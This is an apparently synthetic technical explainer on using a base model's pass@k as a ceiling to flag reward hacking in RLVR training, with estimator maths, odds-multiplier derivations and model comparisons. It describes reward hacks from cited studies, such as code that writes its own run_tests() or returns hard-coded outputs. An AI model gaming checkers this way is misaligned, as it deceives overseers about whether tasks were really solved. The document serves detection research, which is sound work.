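# Base-Model pass@k as a Check for Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning

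## What the check compares

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model using a program to check whether each response earns a reward. For a mathematics problem, the program compares the final answer with an answer key. For a coding problem, it runs the code against a set of tests. Nobody has to grade by hand, which keeps the method cheap. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of errors in such programs, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report that most open reasoning models now rely on RLVR.

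The average reward in an RLVR run can rise because the model solves more problems. It can also rise through reward hacking, where the model finds a kind of wrong response that the program accepts. The two can look the same on a plot of reward against training time.

One possible way to tell reward hacking from real improvement is to have the model from before training try every training problem k times, say 256, and count the share of problems on which the grading program accepts at least one attempt. Studies from 2025 found that RLVR mostly makes a model more reliable at producing answers it could already produce occasionally. A model trained without hacking should therefore score below that share when it gets one attempt per problem. A higher score is good reason to suspect hacking, though the published evidence only partly settles how strong a reason it is.

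### One training step

The base model is the model before reinforcement learning, whether or not it had already been fine-tuned. A rollout is one response sampled from the model during training. The checker, which many papers call the "verifier", is the program, test suite or judge that decides whether a rollout earns reward.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an influential recipe for reinforcement learning. Each training step takes 32 questions and samples 16 rollouts for each, 512 in all; smaller runs often use 8 per question. Suppose one of the questions comes from the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition. It asks how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of certain items, and the answer is 73. The model writes 16 solutions, each with its final answer in a marked box, and the checker compares the boxed number with 73. If four match, those four get reward 1 and the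 other twelve get 0.

The check ignores everything in the solution except the final answer. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a base model's solution to this problem as an example of a correct response. The model writes 1,924 for a sum that comes to 2,024, then subtracts 805 where it should subtract 905. The two errors cancel, so the model still gets the correct answer, 73, and an answer-matching checker would give it full credit.

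The update then follows group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO compares each rollout's reward with the average of its group, then makes rollouts above the average more probable and those below it less probable. With four accepted out of sixteen, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each accepted rollout gets a weight of about +1.73 and each rejected one about −0.58. If all sixteen earn the same reward, every weight is zero and the problem contributes nothing to that update. A very hard problem therefore affects training only once a rollout is accepted. Gupta and Joshi add that GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including wrong responses.

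Training reward here means the share of rollouts on the training problems that the checker accepts. The reward in a training log may also include other terms. DeepSeek adds a bonus for correct formatting, and some coding set-ups give a small reward just for compiling. These extras have to be removed before the logged reward can be compared with a success rate.

### What counts as a hack

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, define reward hacking as exploiting flaws in the reward signal to obtain high reward without accomplishing the intended task. They train small models on LeetCode programming problems with two deliberate loopholes. In one set-up, the model is told that a function called run_tests() will evaluate its solution but isn't shown the function. The model can write its own run_tests(), and code that passes it earns full reward. In the other, the prompt includes a few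 example tests, and code that passes only those tests earns full reward. In one rollout, for a grid-colouring problem, the code returns fixed numbers for three grid sizes and 0 for all others.

The training checker is the program that assigns the reward during training. To find out which accepted rollouts solve their problem, a researcher also needs a strict checker, which is more thorough and is used only to determine correctness. For code, the strict checker is usually a longer test suite.

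Loopholes also occur without anyone planting them. MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises that many groups train on, has few tests per exercise, and an extended version called MBPP+ adds more. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) looks for loopholes before training by sampling solutions from the base model and flagging those that pass MBPP's tests but fail MBPP+'s. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) notes that multiple-choice questions have an inherent loophole, because a model can earn reward by guessing.

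### Pass@k and how to estimate it

Pass@k is the probability that the checker accepts at least one of k independent responses to a problem, usually averaged over problems. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) used it to measure OpenAI's Codex, an early code-writing model. Codex solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with 100 attempts each.

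If a single response succeeds with probability p, all k responses fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so pass@k for that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The Codex paper shows three problems on which the model's p was 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. The formula gives:

| Problem | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.900 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Middling | 0.170 | 0.845 | 1.000 |
| Hard | 0.005 | 0.049 | 0.394 |
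| Average | 0.358 | 0.631 | 0.798 |

Pass@k has to be computed for each problem before averaging, as in the definition that *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) uses. Putting the average success rate of 0.358 straight into the formula gives a pass@10 of 0.988 instead of the correct 0.631, because this gives all three problems the same success rate when their actual rates are very different.

In practice nobody knows p. What one has is a count: c accepted responses out of n samples, with n at least as large as k. Chen and colleagues estimate pass@k for each problem as

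1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. The fraction is the share of all possible k-sized handfuls that contain no success. Take ten samples with two successes and k = 5. There are 252 ways to pick five of the ten, and 56 of them miss both successes, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252 = 0.78.

Using the observed success rate as p, which here gives 1 − 0.8^5 = 0.67, underestimates pass@k on average. Suppose a model solves a problem half the time, so that its true pass@2 is 0.75, and a researcher draws two samples. This method gives 0, 0.75 or 1 when zero, one or two of them succeed, which averages 0.625 over many repetitions. The unbiased estimator gives 0, 1 or 1, which averages 0.75. Erring low is the bad direction for this check, because an underestimate of the base model's pass@k can make an ordinary training run look suspicious.

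### The procedure

1. Keep a copy of the base model, and sample at least k responses from it to every training problem, with the same prompts and token limit as in training.
2. Score those responses with the training checker, loopholes and all.
3. Estimate pass@k for each problem and average the results. This average is the ceiling.
4. During training, compare the training reward with the ceiling. If the reward rises above it, that is an alarm.

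Both sides of the comparison have to come from the same checker, because otherwise the argument for the ceiling doesn't hold. Step 4 can also be done per problem, by comparing the trained model's acceptance rate on each problem with the base model's pass@k on that problem.

If the average reward exceeds the average ceiling, at least one problem must exceed its own ceiling, so the per-problem form flags every case that the averaged form does. It also easily flags cases that the averaged form misses. For example, suppose there are 100 training problems, with an average ceiling of 70% and an average training reward of 40%. The model then finds a trick that gets wrong answers accepted every time on ten problems that the base model never passes. The average reward rises to 50%, still far below 70%, so the averaged form flags nothing, even though the reward on each of those ten problems is 100%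 and the ceiling is zero.

The finer, per-problem comparison is noisy. If the base model solves a problem once in 200 tries on average, a batch of 100 samples will contain no successes about 61% of the time. The estimated ceiling for that problem is then zero, so even one legitimate accepted rollout raises an alarm. The per-problem comparison needs some tolerance for sampling error before anyone can use it.

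Yue and colleagues report results that illustrate the averaged form of the check. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems. On those problems, the base model's pass@1 was 9.9% and its pass@256 was 67.2%. After 450 steps, the trained model's pass@1 was 42.5%, almost 25 points below the base model's pass@256, so the check does not flag the run.

### Why honest training should stay under the ceiling

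One success among k attempts is enough for pass@k, so pass@k can never be lower than pass@1. In symbols, 1 − (1 − p)^k ≥ p for every k ≥ 1, and averaging over problems does not disturb this. Suppose now that training has left the model's pass@k no higher than the base model's. Then

trained pass@1 ≤ trained pass@k ≤ base pass@k.

The left end is the training reward and the right end is the ceiling. If the reward is above the ceiling by more than sampling error, the second inequality must be false. An alarm in the averaged form shows that, given k attempts at each problem, the trained model gets a response past the training checker on more of the problems than the base model did.

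The alarm does not show that the new responses are hacks, since a model that had really learned some new mathematics could trigger it too. There is reason to suspect a hack because Yue and colleagues found, on mathematics, code and visual problems, that the base model catches up with the trained model and overtakes it once k is large enough. *DeepSeekMath* had given a hint of this a year earlier, reporting that reinforcement learning improved the majority vote over many samples but not pass@k. If honest RLVR does not usually raise pass@k, then a run that raises it is unusual, and somebody should read the rollouts.

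A trained model's pass@1 can stay below the base model's pass@k even when training has raised its pass@k, so a score under this ceiling does not rule out reward hacking. Suppose k = 10 and there are two problems. The base model solves the first half the time and never solves the second, so its pass@10 is about 0.999 on the first and 0 on the second, and the ceiling is their average, 0.50. After training, the model still solves the first half the time, and 30% of its attempts at the second are accepted. Its average pass@10 has nearly doubled to 0.985, but its average pass@1 is 0.40, which is under the ceiling. The averaged comparison therefore misses the change on the second problem, whether it came from a new skill or a trick.

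Yue and colleagues do not propose this check, which is an inference from these findings, but they use the same comparison. Their "sampling efficiency gap" is the difference between the trained model's pass@1 and the base model's pass@256, and they treat a large gap as a sign that training algorithms have much room to improve. For a hacking check, the same gap serves as a safety margin. Their paper discusses hacking mainly as lucky guessing, which could inflate pass@k on mathematics. To test for this, they read the solutions to the hardest grade-school problems by hand and found at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of the 25 such problems the base model had solved. This is some evidence that pass@k on mathematics problems reflects mathematical ability, at least for that model and those problems.

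### Four ways it can turn out

A run's reward can come from real solutions or from hacking, and the check may or may not flag the run.

| | Alarm | Silence |
|---|---|---|
| Run is hacking | correct alarm | missed hack |
| Run is honest | false alarm | correct silence |

Which row a run belongs in depends on a strict checker and on a threshold for the share of rollouts that must be hacks. Deng and colleagues date the onset of hacking to the first step at which at least half of the rollouts are hacks. Other thresholds are just as defensible and would move some runs from one row to the other. A run's row can also change during training. A run may count as a missed hack at step 100 and as a correct alarm at step 400, and that 300-step delay matters to an engineer deciding when to stop the run.

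False alarms come from runs that gain real ability without reward hacking, and from ceilings that are too low. Base models tend to ramble, and *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) warns that a tight token limit cuts off their responses far more often than a trained model's. A truncated response usually counts as wrong, which makes the base model's pass@k too low.

The check can miss hacks because the ceiling includes the base model's own hacks, which the training checker accepts too. If the base model exploits a loophole in just 1% of its responses to a problem, its pass@256 on that problem is 92%, and training can make the hack almost universal there without reaching the ceiling. Base models do exploit loopholes. According to Gupta and Joshi, the original MBPP tests accept 15.3% of the base-model samples that the extended tests reject, although on inspection only about half of the accepted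 samples were actually wrong.

As of December 2026, no published study seems to have run the check on a collection of honest and hacking runs and counted how many fall in each cell. Researchers have tested other early signs of hacking. *Predictable GRPO* (2026) compares how fast the reward rises on training problems and on held-out ones, and treats a slower rise on the held-out problems as the sign of hacking. *Reward hacking indicators*, from the open research group EleutherAI, estimates how likely a model is to produce exploits while they are still rare, but early in training it underestimates the absolute rate by orders of magnitude.

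The most similar method is that of Deng and colleagues, who also sample the model before training. They combine those samples with records of a few smaller training runs to predict when hacking will take over, with a median error of 11.3% on held-out training recipes. They needed the extra runs because the base model's hacking rate does not by itself determine when this happens. In their data, a model that hacked more often at the outset could take much longer to reach the point where hacks dominated than one that hardly hacked at all. The pass@k ceiling, by contrast, uses only base-model samples.

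## What the mathematics of repeated sampling allows

So far the ceiling rests on Yue and colleagues' experiments, in which RLVR did not raise pass@k once k was large. One can prove that an honest run cannot exceed the ceiling, but only when the training objective penalises departures from the base model fairly heavily. With a light penalty, or none, a trained model's pass@1 on a hard problem can be far above the base model's pass@k. In practice the tighter limit is that a solution the base model almost never produces will rarely turn up during training either.

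### Training multiplies the odds

For a given problem, let p be the probability that the checker accepts a response from the base model, and let s be that probability after training. Suppose the training objective is the expected reward minus a penalty of λ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the base model, which measures how far the trained model's distribution has moved from the base model's. One can estimate it by sampling many responses from the trained model and averaging the natural logarithm of how many times more probable each one is under the trained model than under the base model. The unit is the nat, and one nat corresponds to a typical factor of e, about 2.7.

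The checker pays the same reward for every accepted response. The cheapest way to raise the acceptance rate from p to s is therefore to scale up all the accepted responses by the same factor, s/p, and scale down all the rejected ones by (1 − s)/(1 − p). This costs a divergence of

D = s ln(s/p) + (1 − s) ln((1 − s)/(1 − p)).

The objective is then s − λD, and setting its derivative with respect to s to zero gives

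s/(1 − s) = e^(1/λ) × p/(1 − p).

*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proves that an idealised training update multiplies the odds of success by e^(1/λ), the same factor for every problem. It also shows that such an update cannot lower pass@k on any problem, so the drops people measure at large k in real models must come from something the idealisation leaves out.

Here is what the formula does to problems of different difficulty:

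| Base model's success rate | λ = 0.5 (odds × 7.4) | λ = 0.2 (odds × 148) | λ = 0.1 (odds × 22,026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% | 94% | 99.96% |
| 1 in 1,024 | 0.7% | 12.7% | 95.6% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0007% | 0.015% | 2.2% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the last row is out of reach for every λ, and a language model hardly ever assigns a probability of exactly zero. The softmax, the function that turns the model's raw scores into probabilities, gives every token a positive probability, so every response that the generation rules permit has some chance of appearing. But the rules can give a solution a probability of zero, either because it is longer than the token limit or because it needs an unlikely token that the sampler discards. Samplers discard such tokens under the common "top-p" setting of 0.95, which Wu and colleagues used. A ceiling measured with top-p sampling therefore applies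 to a slightly different model from the one that trains without it.

By the same formula, the ceiling is safe if the odds multiplier is no larger than k, because s then cannot exceed the base model's pass@k for any p. (If o is the base odds, p/(1 − p), the base model fails k times in a row with probability 1/(1 + o)^k, and the trained model fails once with probability at least 1/(1 + ko), which is never smaller.) For k = 256, this requires λ to be at least about 0.18. Below that, s will exceed the ceiling on problems that are hard enough. At p = 1/1,024, the base model's pass@256 is 22%, and the table gives 95.6% for a trained model with λ = 0.1. Wu and colleagues treat the penalty as optional, and without it nothing in the objective limits the multiplier.

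Real training does not multiply the odds of success by the same factor on every problem. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) reports two problems from the 2024 AIME that the same base model solved equally often, 14 times in 128. ProRL, which Nvidia trained from that base model with an unusually long course of RLVR, solved one of them 105 times in 128, a 37-fold increase in the odds, and never solved the other. Yang explains the difference with the same formula. If training also sharpens the base model's existing preferences, as lowering the sampling temperature would, the formula gains a term that differs from problem to problem. Sharpening does little harm when the base model's wrong answers are scattered, but when most of them agree on one answer, it makes that answer more common too.

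### How far the model has to move

One might still hope that going from 1 in 1,024 to 90% requires such a large change to the model that ordinary training would not manage it. The expression for D above answers this, because it is also a minimum. By the data-processing inequality, summarising two distributions can never make them look further apart. The divergence between whole responses is therefore at least the divergence between their summaries, and "accepted or rejected" is one such summary. For p = 1/1,024 and s = 0.9,

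D = 0.9 × ln(921.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1001) ≈ 6.14 − 0.23 ≈ 5.9 nats.

The 5.9 nats are for the entire response, however long. On mathematics benchmarks, Wu and colleagues measured an average uncertainty of 0.44 nats per token for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the model ProRL started from, and its responses averaged about 10,400 tokens. That makes very roughly 4,600 nats of uncertainty per response, and 5.9 nats is about a tenth of 1% of it. The trained model can write nearly everything as before if it chooses differently at the few places that decide the answer.

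Best-of-k sampling gives another way to see how near the ceiling is. It draws k responses from the base model and keeps the one with the highest reward. When the reward is just accept or reject, this procedure succeeds whenever at least one of the k responses does, so its success rate is exactly pass@k. In other words, the ceiling is the score of the base model with a filter on its output. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that the filtered model's divergence from the unfiltered one is at most

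ln k − (k − 1)/k.

Earlier papers used this expression as the exact value, but it can be far too high. If the base model succeeds half the time, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2 (about 0.69 nats) for any k, while the expression keeps growing with k.

For k = 256 the bound is 4.55 nats, so a trained model could match the ceiling on every problem while staying within that distance of the base model on each. Reaching 90% on the 1-in-1,024 problem by filtering requires k = 2,357, for which the bound is 6.8 nats and the actual distance is the 5.9 nats given earlier. None of these distances is large, so distance from the base model gives no reason to expect honest training to stop at the ceiling.

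### The solution has to turn up first

The calculations above describe the best model under the objective but leave out how training reaches it. RLVR can reinforce only the solutions that appear in its rollouts.

Suppose that a run samples 16 rollouts per question, as DeepSeek does, and visits each question ten times. That makes 160 rollouts per question. If the base model solves a question once in 1,024 tries and nothing else changes in the meantime, the chance that at least one of the 160 succeeds is

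1 − (1 − 1/1,024)^160 ≈ 14%.

So about six in seven questions of this difficulty earn no reward in the whole run. Each question would need about 710 rollouts for an even chance of earning any, and 2,357 for a 90% chance. The last figure matches the filter's because the calculation is the same.

When a success does appear, GRPO gives it a large weight. One accepted rollout in a group of 16 gets +3.87, compared with +1.73 each when four are accepted, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which is small when nearly all the rewards are zero. Even so, the update may not raise the probability enough for another success to appear the next time the question is sampled. Meanwhile, updates from other questions keep changing the model. A question whose rollouts all fail contributes no update to counter them, so in Yang's working model some of these questions drift to a success rate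 of zero.

This is a better reason than the objective to expect honest runs to stay under the ceiling. Training that draws a few hundred rollouts per question produces roughly the solutions that a few hundred base-model samples would contain. But the argument treats each question separately and assumes that its success rate stays constant until the first success. Both assumptions fail when questions have something in common.

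### Long chains of steps

When Yue and colleagues' paper came out, a reader raised this problem in an online discussion. Suppose a task needs 20 correct steps and the base model gets each step right half the time, independently. It completes the task with probability 0.5^20, or about once in a million tries. If training raises the success rate on each step to 95%, the model completes the task 0.95^20 ≈ 36% of the time. No individual step was beyond the base model, but its pass@256 for the whole task was about 0.02%, so the check would flag a modest improvement in reliability as possible reward hacking.

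Another reader gave an example with arithmetic. Suppose the base model adds two five-digit numbers correctly 35% of the time and the trained model 99.98% of the time. On single sums, the base model's pass@20 is already 99.98%, so the check would not flag the trained model at k = 20. If each problem instead contains ten sums and a response must get all ten right, the base model succeeds about once in 36,000 tries, its pass@256 is 0.7%, and the trained model scores 99.8%. The models' ability and training are the same in both cases, and only the number of sums per problem has changed.

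The reply in that discussion was that this does not support the more ambitious hopes for reinforcement learning. If training only makes single steps reliable, performance on a long task can improve enormously, but the improvement stops once every step is reliable, and the trained model has no steps that the base model lacked. Someone answered that "the base model could already do it" means little at such odds, since almost any text has some probability under a broad enough distribution. How far RLVR can go remains an open question. But even if training adds no new steps, an honest run can go far above the base model's ceiling on whole tasks, which is what matters for the check.

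Training still has to find a first success. If each step succeeds half the time and the checker rewards only answers with all 20 steps correct, the first reward takes about a million rollouts. The model therefore has to become reliable at the steps elsewhere first, for instance on shorter problems that use the same steps. It solves a five-step problem about once in 32 tries, so a group of 16 rollouts has a 40% chance of containing a success. If practice on such problems raises the success rate of each step to 70%, the model solves the 20-step task about once in 1,250 tries instead of once in a million. Some experiments have built up multi-step skills this way, and some of their runs without reward hacking surpassed the base model.

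*When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (Barzilai, Wolf and Basri, 2026) analyzes a formal model in which a response is a sequence of steps. At each step the language model picks one of several skills it already has, and the checker evaluates only the final result. The outcome of training depends on the probability of acceptance when the model picks a given skill at a given step, divided by the probability when it doesn't. If this ratio exceeds 1 by a fixed margin for the right skill at every step and is below 1 for all wrong skills, training finds the right sequence in a number of iterations that grows with the square of the sequence's length.

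Without such a margin, the time can grow exponentially. Their example is a puzzle in which the model must multiply a hidden subset of d plus and minus signs. A nearly correct subset gives the right product half the time, the same as guessing, so the checker's verdict gives almost no information about any individual choice. For d = 20, the margin is about one in half a million.

The proof also assumes that, for each sampled prompt, the trainer keeps drawing responses until the checker accepts one. This hides how many draws are needed to find a success, which on the 20-step task would be about a million per prompt at the start. If a wrong step spoils the final answer only half the time, the starting success rate rises to 0.75^20, or about 1 in 315, and an ordinary run could find a success.

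### The leash

Wu and colleagues accept that a trained model's probabilities are never exactly zero, so they define what a model can reach in practice. A question is in a model's "empirical support" if the checker accepts at least one of a fixed number of sampled responses. They then sort the questions into four groups, according to whether both models, only the base model, only the trained model, or neither solves them. They use the term "invisible leash" for the pattern they found, in which both models solve most questions and the trained model loses more questions than it gains relative to the base model. For the second version of ProRL, both models solved 2,388 questions, the trained model lost 175 and gained 48, and neither solved the remaining 793. Total losses exceeded total gains for all eight trained models they examined.

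This is weaker than its name suggests as a theory of why honest training stays under a ceiling, because it summarises measurements and does not derive a limit. "Out of support" means only that the base model failed n times. After 8,192 attempts with no success, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1 in 2,700 (the 95% upper bound), and the multiplier for λ = 0.1 would raise that to 89%. Large samples have the opposite problem, because lucky guesses also count as successes. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing will almost certainly succeed at least once in 8,192 tries.

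One of Wu and colleagues' cases shows how much the check depends on k. On a graph-colouring task with 20 vertices, the base model's pass@1 was 0.0%, its pass@256 was 28.7% and its pass@4,096 was 90.1%. ProRL, whose training included puzzles from the same collection, had a pass@1 of 88.1%. If these had been the training problems, a ceiling at k = 256 would have flagged ProRL for exceeding it by almost 60 points, but a ceiling at k = 4,096 would not have flagged it. Wu and colleagues suggest two explanations for such gains that don't involve reward hacking. Training may teach the model to combine partly reliable operations into a complete solution, as in the compounding argument, or to write answers in the format that the checker expects. They cleaned up the base model's formatting before scoring, so the first explanation seems more likely here, though they tested neither.

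They also compared RLVR with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate worked solutions, using the same base model and training set for both. At 256 samples, fine-tuning did not lose coverage on any of six mathematics benchmarks, whereas the reinforcement-learning algorithm lost some on four. This fits the discovery argument, because imitation supplies solutions that the model would otherwise have to find itself.

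### Strategies that many problems share

Most of the arithmetic so far treats each problem as if it had its own model, but one set of parameters serves them all. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, published in October 2026, accounts for this. It represents a model as a set of weights over strategies, where each strategy has some probability of solving each problem. Training shifts weight exponentially towards strategies with higher average reward across all problems.

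The main theorem is that if each strategy is the only way to solve some of the problems, then every update that raises average pass@1 must lower the success rate on at least one problem. The weights sum to 1, so raising one strategy's weight lowers another's, and the success rate falls on problems that only the other strategy can solve. By a second theorem, if the hardest problems depend entirely on strategies that earn less than average, the base model's pass@k must overtake the trained model's at some large k. But if every problem had its own separate model, idealised training would never lower any problem's success rate.

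According to the abstract, reinforcement "cannot widen the reasoning frontier". That claim is stronger than the theorems, which hold only under certain conditions. Being the best strategy on some problem isn't enough to meet them, for example. The paper gives a case with two specialists and a third strategy that is nearly as good as each specialist on that specialist's problem and far better on a third problem. Moving weight to the third strategy makes no problem worse.

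Even where the main theorem applies, the trained model's pass@1 can exceed the base model's pass@k. Suppose that, out of 100 problems, strategy A always solves 90 and strategy B always solves the other 10, but neither solves any of the other's problems. The base model uses A one time in a thousand and B otherwise. Its pass@256 is about 23% on A's problems and 100% on B's, so its average pass@256, the ceiling for the check, is 30%. If training then moves 99% of the weight to A, average pass@1 becomes 89%, nearly three times the ceiling, and the averaged check raises an alarm. This happens even though pass@1 on B's problems falls from 99.9% to 1%, the loss that the theorem predicts.

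A strategy that works for every problem is also more likely to be discovered, because it can turn up in any rollout. If it appears once in 1,024 tries and each training step has 512 rollouts, the chance of at least one success is 39% in the first step and above 99% within ten. A solution that appears at the same rate but works for only one problem had a 14% chance of turning up in 160 rollouts. Once the shared strategy is found, the same update improves performance on every problem in the training set.

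### The same arithmetic for hacks

These derivations hold regardless of why the checker accepts a response. The odds formula multiplies the probability of every accepted response by the same factor, whether the response is a correct proof or exploits a loophole. A hack with a base rate of 1 in 1,024 needs the same 5.9 nats to reach 90% as a correct solution with that base rate, and has the same 14% chance of appearing in 160 rollouts. Improvements also compound across the steps of a hack, since a model can separately become reliable at finding a test file, reading the expected outputs and writing them into its code.

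The theorems about strategies carry over too. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* makes an exception to its main result when one strategy is at least as good as all the others on every problem, because training can then move weight to it without making anything worse. A general-purpose hack fits this description well. For instance, a self-written run_tests() in Deng and colleagues' set-up works on any problem. But an honest habit can also fit it, such as finishing before the token limit or putting the answer where the checker looks for it.

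Barzilai and colleagues give a small example in which training settles on a lower-reward answer. The prompt is either 1 or 2, with equal probability, and the response is two digits. The checker accepts "1, 1" after either prompt, and "2, 2" only after a 1. Always answering "1, 1" earns full reward. But if the base model starts out choosing 1 less than a third of the time at each step, training converges on "2, 2", which earns half. Because training reinforces the responses that the checker accepts often enough from the base model, a hack can win over a real solution that would earn more.

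The symmetry between hacking and honest runs limits what any theorem could do for the check. A proof that reward-maximising training stays under the base model's pass@k would cover both kinds of run, so the check would never raise an alarm. Alarms are possible only because runs can exceed this ceiling, and the mathematics allows both kinds to exceed it. Suppose that in each of two runs, one strategy gets past the checker on every problem, no other strategy ever does, and the base model uses it once in 10,000 responses. The ceiling at k = 256 is 2.5% in both runs, and the reward climbs to nearly 100%. The strategy is a trick that passes the tests without a solution in one run and a method that solves the problems in the other. The check receives identical numbers from both runs, so it has to return the same verdict. Judging which explanation is likelier requires knowing how often each kind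 of run exceeds the ceiling in practice.

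## Comparisons of released models with their base models

Only measurements can show how often honest runs exceed the ceiling. Most of the available measurements come from published models trained with RLVR, which anyone can sample alongside their base models on the same problems. These runs were probably mostly honest, because the trained models also improved on benchmarks outside their training data, and a trick that exploits the training checker would seldom work on those benchmarks.

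These comparisons differ from the check in two ways. Most compare trained pass@k with base pass@k, whereas the check compares trained pass@1 with base pass@k, which makes an honest run less likely to exceed the base model's score. Most also use benchmark problems rather than the training problems, on which a trained model tends to do better, so an honest run is more likely to exceed the base model's score in the check.

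### Where the curves cross

For mathematics, Yue and colleagues used four base models: three sizes of Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The open project SimpleRL-Zoo had trained all four with GRPO on two standard problem sets, GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (school competition problems). Yue and colleagues also tested Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, which do well on the AIME, two coding models, and a model they trained on geometry problems with diagrams. Each base model and its trained version got the same prompt, without worked examples, and usually 128 to 1,024 attempts per problem.

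The base models usually overtook the trained ones once k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems, the 32B base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. Oat-Zero and DAPO started with leads of up to nearly 30 points on the 2024 AIME but still fell behind as k grew.

Yue and colleagues also list which problems each model solved at least once. Of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, the 7B base model solved 23 and its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. On a range of about 50 programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20. Both solved 19 of these, so the trained model solved one problem that the base model did not and missed four that it did. If these had been training problems, the per-problem form of the check would have flagged the one that only the trained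 model solved.

To show that the trained model's reasoning was already available before training, the paper measured how probable the trained model's solutions were under the base model. They were about as probable as the base model's more typical responses. This is weak evidence because it covers only two AIME problems, with 16 responses each, and because the measure averages over all the tokens in a response, so a change in the few tokens that decide the answer would barely affect it.

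### How much room the ceiling leaves

The most relevant numbers for the check come from the runs that Yue and colleagues did themselves, because they also report scores on the training problems. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems with GRPO and five other algorithms, and held back 821 problems from the same source. On the held-out problems, they report that base pass@256 exceeded trained pass@1 by 42.6 to 43.9 points, depending on the algorithm. The pass rates they list imply a slightly wider range, 41.0 to 45.3. Taken at face value, these figures mean that a hack would have to add more than 40 points to the reward before the averaged check flagged it.

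That figure is too high for a real training run, because the check looks at the training problems. In the GRPO run, the room under the ceiling shrank quickly there and hardly at all on the held-out problems:

| Training step | Pass@1, training problems | Room under the ceiling | Pass@1, held-out problems | Room under the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 57.3 | 10.2 | 58.9 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 41.1 | 25.1 | 44.0 |
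| 300 | 33.6 | 33.6 | 27.1 | 42.0 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 24.7 | 28.3 | 40.8 |

Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 rose by 16.4 points on the training problems and by 3.2 on the others. The model was most likely learning the answers to the training problems. If it had kept improving at the pace of the last 150 steps, it would have reached the ceiling after roughly 400 more, without exploiting a loophole. The pace would probably have slowed, but the check is clearly poorly suited to long runs on small training sets.

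The room below the ceiling can also be expressed as the share of rollouts that must be hacks for the reward to reach it. Suppose a hack works on every problem and the model uses it in a random share h of its rollouts, while solving problems at the usual rate in the rest. The reward then reaches the ceiling when h = (ceiling − honest pass@1)/(1 − honest pass@1), which is 0.411/0.739, or 56% of all rollouts, at step 150 and 43% at step 450. If the model hacked only where it would otherwise have failed, 41% and 25% would be enough. Deng and colleagues count hacking as beginning when half of the rollouts are hacks. By that definition, the averaged check would catch a hack spread evenly over the rollouts too late at step 150, but in time at step 450.

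The argument for the ceiling also depends on training not raising pass@k, which was only roughly true in these runs. Six algorithms were tested on three problem sets (the 2,000 training problems, the 821 held-out ones and 500 problems from MATH), giving 18 comparisons at k = 256. The trained model was ahead in ten of them, including all six on MATH. But its largest lead was 1.2 points, and on the training problems only one algorithm produced a lead, of half a point. Differences this small don't matter when the room is 25 points or more. Raising the number of rollouts per problem from 8 to 32 improved the trained model's pass@k slightly, as expected if discovery is the bottleneck, but the base model still overtook it.

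### A stricter test of the crossings

Yue and colleagues read the crossings off plotted curves. Chen Yang objects that this is not enough to show that two curves cross. The estimates for k = 100 and k = 101 reuse the same samples, so their errors are correlated, and separate error bars at each k give little information about the curve as a whole. Yang instead takes the difference between trained and base pass@k on each problem, averages over problems, and computes a band that contains the entire true difference curve with 95% probability. Yang counts a crossing as supported only if the whole band lies above zero at some k and below zero at some larger k.

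Yang applied this test to nine released models on 1,000 problems, with token limits between about 3,000 and 16,000. All four SimpleRL-Zoo models from Yue and colleagues' study appeared to cross below their base models, at values of k between 25 and 74. At these token limits, the test supported a crossing for only one of the nine models, the 7B SimpleRL-Zoo model. Its band dropped below zero from k = 114 onwards, by less than a tenth of a point, and the result does not hold after correcting for testing several models at once.

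A test that finds no crossing is weak evidence against one, because the losses are small and hard to detect. For ProRL, the Nvidia model, Yang estimates that a test with 1,000 problems and 256 samples per problem would have only a 21% chance of revealing a loss of the size the data suggest.

Whether these crossings are real hardly matters for the hacking check. In six of the nine comparisons, trained and base pass@k at the largest k were within 2.5 points of each other, with either one ahead. Base pass@k therefore approximates trained pass@k well even where it isn't a strict upper bound, and trained pass@1 is lower than both. In two of the other three comparisons, the base model rarely finished its answers, which is a separate problem.

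Yang then ran a cleaner test, with 1,060 competition problems that did not overlap with the training data of DeepScaleR, one of the models in the test. Each model had 128 attempts per problem and a limit of about 32,000 tokens. DeepScaleR and ProRL started from the same 1.5B base model, and the other two from the same 7B one. The last column follows from Yang's other figures:

| Trained model | Base pass@1 | Trained pass@1 | Trained lead at k = 128 | Problems only the base model solved | Problems only the trained model solved |
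|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 60% | 68% | −2.0 points | 33 | 12 |
| ProRL-1.5B | 60% | 72% | −2.1 points | 33 | 11 |
| AceReason-7B | 74% | 80% | +0.8 points | 14 | 22 |
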